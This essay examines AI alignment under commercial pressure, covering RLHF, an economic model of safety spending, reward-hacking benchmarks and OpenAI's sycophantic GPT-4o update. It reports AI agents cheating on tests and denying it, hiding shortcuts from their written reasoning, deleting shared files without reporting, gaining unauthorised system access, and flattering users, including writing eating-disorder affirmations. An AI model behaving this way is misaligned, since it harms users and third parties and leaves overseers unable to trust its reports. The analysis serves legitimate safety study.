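# Alignment and the Future of Advanced AI under Commercial Pressure

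## What alignment is, and why AI's future may depend on it

In artificial intelligence, alignment means that a system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. The word also refers to research aimed at achieving this. Most of the systems concerned are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then write, code and carry out tasks on request. Developers train these models rather than writing their rules by hand, repeatedly adjusting each one until its answers score well. A model can learn to score well without adopting the aim that the score was meant to represent. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, would have to solve this problem while competing with one another for customers, capital and staff.

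Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an AI agent, a model that can operate software by itself, to reconcile the month's accounts, which are out by $40. An aligned agent finds the missing entry or tells the owner that it could not. A misaligned agent might return accounts that still do not balance. The owner would quickly notice and might switch to another product. This is visible misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that customers notice in ordinary use and can hold against the product. The agent might instead invent a $40 bank charge to make the accounts balance, which would please the owner more than an honest admission that it could not find the error. This is hidden misalignment, which includes bad behaviour that customers cannot see and bad behaviour that appears only in rare or future situations.

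It also matters who bears the cost. If the tax office fines the owner over the invented charge, the cost is private. It falls on the buyer, who now has a reason to choose a different product. But suppose the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to look for the missing $40 in the invoices. The supplier never bought the agent, and the agent's price does not reflect the supplier's loss. Economists call this an external cost, and factory smoke is the textbook case.

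Customers can punish a seller only for faults they notice, and they have little reason to do so when the fault hurts somebody else. A seller loses a sale when columns don't add up, but may lose nothing over the invented charge or the break-in, at least until a tester, a journalist or a court exposes them.

### The argument in steps

Many people who build or study AI say that its future depends on alignment. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

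1. The capability of AI systems is rising fast.
2. The methods for controlling those systems are imperfect.
3. AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, so capability may outrun the people trying to improve the methods of control.
4. Whether alignment keeps up therefore decides which systems companies can safely release, which ones people can trust with more autonomy, and which ones somebody must hold back.

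Few people now dispute that AI has become more capable. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier models could barely write a line of sensible code, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI companies. AI has since solved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes a mathematical world in disarray over it.

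In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could set off an "intelligence explosion". The current term is recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gathers the recent figures. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence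 METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check METR's estimate.

AI can also write a large share of the code without contributing a large share of the progress. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected in a September 2026 note that delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process and speeding up a field are separate achievements. He observes that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need their engineers and ship only moderately faster. In a chart Anthropic had published of its own research work, the highest level of automation still stood at zero.

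Even so, the argument depends mostly on this step, AI building AI. Without it, imperfect control is normal for a young technology, and engineers can find a fault, fix it, and sell a better model next year. If the loop closes, and models are developed by other models without people, a fault in one can pass into its successors before anyone understands it. Narayanan accepts this. He thinks people need not supervise every task as long as they keep enough points of contact with the whole process, and that a fully closed loop could break that balance. He quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", and that without care it could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand. So the believers and one of their best-known critics disagree much more about how near the closed loop is than about what it would mean.

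The conclusion also has a weakness, because the need for somebody to hold a system back does not guarantee that anybody will. A company can release a badly aligned model, and if the fault is hidden, the model may sell very well. Alignment would then still affect the outcome, but the company would have based its decision to release the model on something else.

### How far alignment has come

Current language models behave fairly well in everyday use. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, judged most of them to be "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He wrote the essay to explain why he was still very worried about future models.

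AI agents now do some of the work of fixing alignment faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built research agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned each agent one known fault to fix, such as deception or sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a target model for about half an hour on a single chip, and repeated the process to raise the scores on public safety tests. Across ten faults, the best methods significantly reduced the bad behaviour while largely preserving the model's general ability. The gains held on a test the agents couldn't access, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also outperformed 28 experienced researchers who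 had up to eight hours each.

That is real progress on faults that Chen and colleagues chose because somebody had already described them and built a test for them. Where no objective test exists, people have to judge the work themselves, and they can miss an automated researcher's mistakes.

Behaviour outside the tests is a harder problem. Alignment training often generalizes poorly, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes the current work of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An agent that has learned not to invent bank charges, for example, may still invent a delivery note.

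Developers are also finding it harder to monitor models for faults that customers cannot see. They have relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey expects this to become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on tools for inspecting a model's internal activity directly.

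Some alignment faults have already had effects in the real world. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access, so the incidents are poor evidence of how the models behave for ordinary customers. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to two alignment faults as well as lax security. One was motivated reasoning, and the other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, the same willingness shown by the agent that breaks into a supplier's computers over $40.

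*Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, guesses at a 20–30% chance that present alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and calls the available tools for controlling how models generalize very crude. Nobody can calculate these odds, but the guess comes from someone who thinks much of the field's current work is great.

### What the believers disagree about

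In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the picture of AI risk as a roll of dice with fixed odds. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had argued for slowing the growth of capability because even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks the same delay would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

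Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wants limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed people. In the statement Landymore reports, those limits "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases". Under a rule like that, progress in alignment would determine how capable AI may become.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, holds a gloomier version of this view. His colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that no one is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States leads China by far less than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. The same argument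 can therefore support a short delay or a long one, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be.

Amodei and Altman both sell the technology they warn about, and warning that a product may become too powerful also advertises its power. Amodei mentions that people have accused Anthropic of hype. This commercial interest is a reason to treat developers' estimates of their own progress with care. It weakens the argument itself less, because Lifland shares its main premises and wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, a position no company would take to promote its products.

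### Other views of what decides AI's course

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that talk of catastrophe is badly overstated. He has long argued that language models lack the grasp of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. He also thinks that intelligence doesn't bring with it a wish to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe as they made jet engines safe, by building and refining it. His claim about planning looks weaker now than when he first made it, given what models did in mathematics in 2026. Amodei also draws on aviation, but he wants mandatory outside testing of frontier models, with a government power to block or reverse a release. Aircraft became safe under that kind of regime, and a crash is hard to miss, but engineers can't fix faults in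 AI that stay hidden.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to slow AI's effects. By "normal" they mean transformative but still under human control, like electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, turning them into products, and people and firms deciding to use them. Each stage limits how quickly AI can spread, so the large economic effects should take decades. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work, and they think drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good. Their argument is persuasive for hospitals, banks and law firms. It fits frontier developers less well, since they can use a new model in their own research almost at once. Narayanan makes an exception for that case in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he says the framework holds unless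 there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement.

Computing power explains how capable an AI system becomes, but not whether it does what its owner intends. Alignment therefore matters even if, as some argue, compute, energy and capital set AI's course. Amodei cites more than a decade of evidence for scaling laws, the regular growth of general ability with computing power. If those laws hold, whoever can pay for the chips and electricity will own the most capable systems. Alignment research needs the same chips and staff as products do, and the people who supply the capital have a say in how much of each it gets.

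*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) accepts that alignment is necessary but argues that it is not enough. It uses the word more broadly, to mean how well any system, including an economy or a state as well as an AI model, satisfies what people want. On its account, economies and states have served people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems could not run without human labour and thought. Even consumer choice depends on labour, since people have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has made up around 60% for over a century.

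If AI replaces human labour, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and production stops following their wishes. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Companies that get rich from AI can use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of using more of it. None of this requires an AI system to disobey. A firm that keeps strict human oversight falls behind a rival that lets AI decide faster, and firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over an economy whose growth figures look excellent. In the harsher one, they can no longer afford land and energy because AI systems put both to more profitable use.

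*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. The objection has force, because the argument requires AI to replace people across nearly the whole economy, and workers who are only partly replaced keep some of their bargaining power. Still, the mechanism is familiar. Each firm gains from handing a decision to AI, while everybody bears the loss of human influence. This loss is a negative externality of products that work exactly as their buyers wish, so it would persist even if the market rewarded every form of alignment a customer could ask for.

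### Three routes for commercial pressure

Commercial pressure can affect alignment through customers, investors and rivals. Customers pay for a model that follows instructions and does not embarrass them, which rewards developers for fixing visible faults. But customers may also reward hidden faults, as when a shop owner prefers an agent whose books always balance, without knowing that it alters the figures.

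Investors expect growth, and alignment work that delays a release costs them revenue now, while the benefit may come years later or go to people who own no shares. But a disaster or a run of lawsuits would cost them a lot of money, so investors who plan far enough ahead might want more alignment work than customers do.

A company's safety practices also depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Amodei distinguishes a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because it expects the others to, from a race to the top, in which one company's safer practice leads the others to copy it. He presents Anthropic as an attempt to start a race to the top. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve its alignment. StanislavKrym's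 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial because the American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

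## Human feedback training, where alignment made products sell

Customers have already paid for alignment on a large scale once, when they adopted ChatGPT, whose training method began as alignment research. Before 2022, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word of web pages and often didn't follow instructions. If asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests, because such lists are common on the web.

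### How the training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

1. **Example answers.** People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them.
2. **Ranked comparisons.** The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them from best to worst. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score.
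3. **Optimization.** The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its scores rise.

The reward model turns rankings into numbers in a simple way. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. The reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

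Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the rankings people gave as probable as possible.

In the third step the language model does not simply chase the highest score. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from the one that came out of step 1:

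r(A) − β · log(P_new(A) / P_old(A))

Here P_new(A) is the probability that the model now gives answer A, P_old(A) is the probability before the third step began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment. A language model trained for long enough to maximize the reward model's score will learn to give answers that score well but that no person would want. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training or testing through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

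### What the 2022 study found

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after testing them for skills such as spotting harmful text. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for the example answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the optimization. In the ranking step, a contractor ordered four to nine answers to each prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a trial version of the product.

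The researchers trained models of three sizes and tested them on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 worked examples to help it follow instructions, contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

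The researchers also tested InstructGPT with a separate group who had produced no training data. That group preferred it at about the same rate as the contractors did, which suggests that the contractors weren't just rewarding the model for having learned their own tastes.

For a business, the comparison between the small model and the large one matters most. Larger models cost more to run, so the alignment work had produced a model that customers liked better and that was far cheaper to run.

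InstructGPT did score lower than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, a term that covers whatever a developer loses in capability, money or time by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. They greatly reduced the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training, predicting ordinary text, into the third step, and contractors liked the resulting model just as much.

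Customers also improved the research by showing what people used the model for. Ouyang and colleagues trained two other versions of GPT-3 on large public collections of language tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to them 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections were mostly tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers did with the product, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

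But the method aligned the model with the answers that a particular group of contractors approved of, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They hadn't written the customers' prompts, so they also had to guess what the customers wanted. The researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final tests. People who rank answers can also favor the ones that please them, which is how sycophancy became a by-product of the method.

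### ChatGPT and what has changed since

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, describing it as a sibling of InstructGPT. The company applied the same three steps to a newer model, but had human trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its release. GPT-3 had been available to software developers since 2020 but had drawn no comparable response.

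Human feedback training was only one reason for ChatGPT's popularity. ChatGPT was also free, ran in a web browser, and used a better model than the original GPT-3. Still, few users would have stayed with a chatbot that answered a question with more questions.

Developers still use human rankings but now depend on them less. Often another AI model does the ranking, following written principles. Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, rewarding them when a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the right result. This training has helped produce agents that work for hours on their own, and no contractor could rank every step they take. It has also changed the shortcuts models can take, from winning over a contractor with a confident wrong answer, as a model might have done in 2022, to rewriting the tests that a program has to pass.

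### The argument that markets will produce alignment

ChatGPT's success supports the argument that commercial pressure can favor alignment. Customers don't want a tool that ignores instructions, so a developer that can't make its models reliable loses sales to one that can, and profit pays for alignment research. The commercial reward for reliability should also grow as models become more capable. A family may put up with a chatbot that gets one recipe in twenty wrong, but no firm would let an agent with that error rate run its payroll.

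Supporters sometimes also point to pressure from outside the market. They argue that if many experts publicly said a new system might get out of control, regulators, newspapers and the company's own board would be unlikely to let it go on sale. Doubt alone could delay a release, so a company that wanted to be first would pay a great deal for an alignment method good enough to convince outsiders. The coronavirus pandemic is a fair comparison, since governments went from near indifference to lockdowns within weeks in early 2020. The comparison is also discouraging, because much of what they did was clumsy and the danger was already visible in hospitals when they acted.

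The strong form of the argument is that ordinary techniques suffice, and developers can go on collecting feedback, testing their models and patching faults, as other engineers do. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced ten known faults, which supports this view. But every version of human feedback depends on somebody recognizing a good answer. People can judge a summary of a page they have read, but they can't reliably judge 100,000 lines of code. In such cases, a method that rewards whatever they approve of will also reward the mistakes they miss.

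The weaker form of the argument is that aligning future systems may require techniques nobody has invented yet, but ordinary commercial incentives are enough to make companies pay for inventing them. The failure of human feedback would not refute this version, because a company without a working method has no reliable product to sell.

Critics reply that buyers pay for systems that appear to do what they want, so companies can profit from misalignment that buyers don't notice, as with the shop owner's invented bank charge.

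A position between these views is that some safety work is profitable and some is not. Developers will fix whatever stops customers from using the product, because they have to. But customers are not asking for solutions to problems that are more speculative or that appear only in systems more capable than today's. Of the positions here, this one fits the evidence best. A company that has fixed everything its customers complain about may therefore conclude that its models are safe, even though it has fixed only the faults that were visible.

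If a good alignment method wins customers, its owner also has a commercial reason to keep it from rivals. OpenAI published its InstructGPT training method in detail, but a company that regarded such a method as its main advantage might keep it secret.

### A model of who pays for safety

Economic theory can make the middle position more precise. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot cuts the agencies' costs but occasionally causes an accident, for instance by giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the basic model, the agency loses money and reputation from an accident, but the provider loses nothing directly.

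Events follow a fixed order. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, each agency bargains with it over a fee, each agency decides how much safety training to add, and the agencies then compete for customers. Tsoy measures safety training in examples, the pieces of data used to train the model, and gives each agency's cost per sale as

c = a + b / N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

N, the safety level of the agency's chatbot, combines the agency's k examples with the provider's n examples, which count for less because they are not specific to travel (ρ lies between 0 and 1). The constant a covers ordinary costs and the accidents that data cannot prevent, b measures how costly the preventable accidents are, and β measures how quickly data reduces them.

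An agency adds examples until the next one costs more than it saves, which gives

N = (β · b · A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

A measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of one example. If the provider already brings the chatbot to this level, the agency adds nothing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two agencies and that accidents cost each of them $1 million a year divided by N, the number of examples. Each example costs an agency $100. The formula gives N as the square root of 1,000,000/100, or 100. At that level, accidents cost the agency $10,000 a year, and one more example would save it about $100, which is what the example costs.

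The provider pays only $1 per example, but suppose that n of its examples are worth only √n of an agency's own. Why would it pay for any, if it bears none of the accident costs? Safety training makes the chatbot more valuable to the agencies, and the provider recovers part of that value when they bargain over the fee:

fee = running costs + φ · S

S is what the agency gains from the chatbot, minus losses from accidents and its own spending on safety, and φ is the provider's bargaining power. If φ is one half and the subscription is annual, the provider does best with 2,500 examples. To each agency, these are worth as much as 50 of its own, so it buys 50 instead of 100 and saves about $5,000. The provider spends $2,500 and takes half of each agency's saving through the fee, about $5,000 in all.

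The provider could save the agencies more money by producing more examples. At 2,500 examples, one more would save the two agencies a total of $2, but the provider would receive only $1 of that, which just covers its cost. If it kept the whole saving, it would produce 10,000 examples, the agencies would need none of their own, and the industry would reach the same safety level for $10,000 instead of $12,500. The agencies would gladly pay for the extra work as a group, but they bargain one at a time, after the provider has already decided how much to do.

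Competition between agencies raises safety here, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rival. Suppose that a quarter of its gain comes at the rival's expense. Two agencies that agreed to maximize their joint profit would ignore that quarter and, with the provider's work unchanged, choose a safety level of about 87. Competing agencies choose 100. This is still below the level of about 115 that would be best for the companies and their customers together, because the agencies don't count the benefit to customers of the lower prices that fewer accidents bring.

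More competitors don't always mean more safety, because they also divide the same profits among more firms, so each has less to gain from preventing accidents. In the example, going from two agencies to four lowers the safety level from 100 to about 91. With ten agencies it rises to about 104, because the provider does all of its work once it can recover the cost from ten customers.

### Audits, fines and subsidies

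The same example allows a comparison of what a regulator might do. The row for no regulation repeats the result above.

| Policy | Provider's examples | Each agency's own examples | Safety level N |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 2,500 | 50 | 100 |
| Audit requires 6,400 examples from the provider | 6,400 | 20 | 100 |
| Audit requires 14,400 examples from the provider | 14,400 | 0 | 120 |
| Agencies must reach a safety level of 120 | 2,500 | 70 | 120 |
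| Fines make preventable accidents four times as costly | 2,500 | 150 | 200 |
| Subsidy pays three quarters of the agencies' data costs | 156 | 188 | 200 |
| Subsidy pays half of the provider's data costs | 10,000 | 0 | 100 |

Auditing the provider can look effective without making the product safer. When an audit requires the provider to do more, the agencies do less, so safety improves only if the requirement exceeds what the market would have reached anyway. A milder audit still helps by shifting work to the provider, which can do it more cheaply.

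Fines raise the safety level considerably without public money. They also lower everyone's profits, so some firms may decide not to use AI, and Tsoy finds the same drawback in strict audits. Subsidies avoid this drawback, but taxpayers pay for them, and a subsidy for one side can displace the other side's work. When the agencies' examples become cheap, the provider's work saves the agencies less money, and the provider nearly stops doing it.

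Making the provider legally liable may achieve less than expected. If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fee to match, and neither safety nor anyone's profit changes. Adding to the total liability has some effect, as fines do.

### What changes when outsiders are harmed

So far every accident has cost the agency money. Now suppose the chatbot also makes false reservations, which leave small hotels with empty rooms. The hotels are not customers of the agency or the provider. Assume that they lose $3 million divided by N for each agency, three times what the agency itself loses.

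Each agency still chooses a safety level of 100, and the hotels lose $30,000 a year for each agency. If the hotels' losses were counted along with the agency's, the best level would be the square root of 4,000,000/100, which is 200. Competition does not raise the level to 200, because no agency wins a traveller from its rival by protecting hotels better.

A fine equal to the hotels' losses, as in the table, would close it, but only if somebody can trace the accident. If the hotels can prove the cause in one case out of ten, the expected fine is a tenth as large, and the agencies stop at about 114. The regulator could set the fine at ten times the damage, but for a large enough disaster that would exceed everything the company owns. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves catastrophic risks out of his model.

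Hidden faults weaken the market incentive for safety even when accidents don't harm outsiders. An agency that notices only a quarter of its accident costs acts as if they were $250,000 divided by N, and its safety level falls from 100 to 50.

Tsoy considers harm to consumers that fines do not cover, and finds that counting it does not necessarily raise the best level of safety spending. Safer chatbots lower costs, lower costs increase sales, and more sales bring more of the accidents that no training can prevent. If training cannot prevent most accidents, the extra sales can cause more harm than the extra training prevents.

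These results are theoretical and assume identical firms, accidents that decline smoothly as data accumulates, and a chatbot that doesn't disrupt the industry. Under those assumptions, they support the weaker form of the market argument only for faults that buyers notice and whose losses they bear themselves.

### Reward hacking as a test

Reward hacking is a useful test of the market argument because buyers have good reason to dislike it but often can't see it. If the argument is right, companies will be reducing reward hacking to keep their customers. Critics would expect them to reduce mainly the kind that buyers can see.

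In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing safety tests of AI models. The reward hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file and finished without reporting the deletion. The person who gave the order got the space, but another team lost a file it was still using.

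Cheating rates varied greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

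These results partly support the market argument, because they show that a commercial developer can build a very capable agent that seldom cheats. Frequent cheating is therefore not an unavoidable result of capability. But the results also show that companies can sell agents that cheat in half their runs or more. Even the best model had a cheating rate of 0.8%. If that rate held in ordinary work, a firm that gave the model 1,000 tasks a day would get about eight cheats a day.

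It is less clear whether buyers respond to such differences. The tracker is only days old, and no sales figures yet show customers switching models because of it. Buyers previously had little independent information because, as InternetUA notes, most public information about the safety of models comes from the companies that make them. Even if the best-scoring models sell best, the reason may be capability, where OpenAI and Anthropic also lead. Both companies also have their own reason to remove cheating, because they use agents heavily in their research and cheating harms them as it does customers.

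Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Of 3,607 reports, 43% concern overeager agents, 17% concern destructive actions, 6% concern reward hacking, and about 1% concern tampering with tests. These percentages are approximate because nobody has verified the reports and an AI model sorted them into categories. The low numbers for cheating could mean that agents seldom cheat in real work, or equally that users notice deleted folders but miss doctored tests.

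Other tests make the second explanation plausible. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. When the institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A buyer therefore can't rely on simply asking the agent whether it did the job properly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. It plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a computer can record when an agent uses one, but an ordinary customer's tasks have no planted loopholes.

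One experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) comes close to recreating the customer's position. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, much as a buyer pays for whatever he can check. In the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work, 33% cheated. Rejecting bad work did little to prevent more cheating once agents could see what others had done. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, and almost all of them copied a cheat labeled "accepted". A firm that catches one dishonest agent in a team may already be too late to stop the rest.

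A better argument for the market side is that commercial pressure may produce more alignment than customers ask for. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small cheats are a warning about settings where more is at stake. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 that fits this view, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If the two are connected, a developer that removes petty cheating to please its customers may also prevent worse behavior that they haven't thought about.

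This depends on the developer removing the cheating, but training could instead teach a model to stop mentioning it. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning describes a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. In either case, someone who judged the model by its reasoning would think it much improved.

Customers who complain only about the shortcuts they can read about push developers to penalize models for mentioning shortcuts. A developer that refuses leaves some unflattering passages in place so that researchers can still learn from them. Few customers would think to pay for that, since a model that never mentions a shortcut looks like the better product.

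## Flattering chatbots, where users rewarded misalignment

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Users' ratings had helped train it, and the people who tried it before release had liked it. Customers may overlook reward hacking because they don't see the shortcut, but these users had read the flattery and approved of it.

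### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined the promising ones into a single model.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI began counting these ratings in the score the model is trained to increase.

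An example with invented numbers shows how this can change a model. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The existing reward signal gives a candid answer 6 points and a flattering one 5. Users' thumbs give the candid answer 3 and the flattering one 6. If the thumbs make up a share w of the total score, then

candid = (1 − w) · 6 + w · 3 = 6 − 3w

flattering = (1 − w) · 5 + w · 6 = 5 + w

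The candid answer scores higher when w is below a quarter. Above that, training favors flattery, even though the older signal still scores the candid answer higher by the same margin. OpenAI believes something like this happened when its combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The new model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk at length with each new model, said it felt slightly off, but several of them were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. By OpenAI's account, the company had to choose between the good results and the testers' vague unease, and it released the model because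 users in the trial had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

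OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer account three days later, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to block launches over behavior or personality problems even when user trials looked good. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for how it weighted the signals, though the company was unusually critical of itself in the account.

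### Why approval is a poor measure

A thumbs up records how a user feels a few seconds after reading an answer. A woman who asks whether to lend her brother $5,000 can rate the advice immediately, but she won't know whether it was good until she sees whether he repays her. Continued use is a similarly flawed measure, because people return to chatbots that agree with them as well as to chatbots that help them. Training on either measure optimizes a chatbot to please people in the moment.

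Personal advice is especially vulnerable to flattery because users can't look up whether it is right, as they can with a date. For example, a user who is told she was right to stop speaking to her sister has no reference to check that against.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models take the user's side in personal disputes. The study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Eleven models from 2025 and earlier, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

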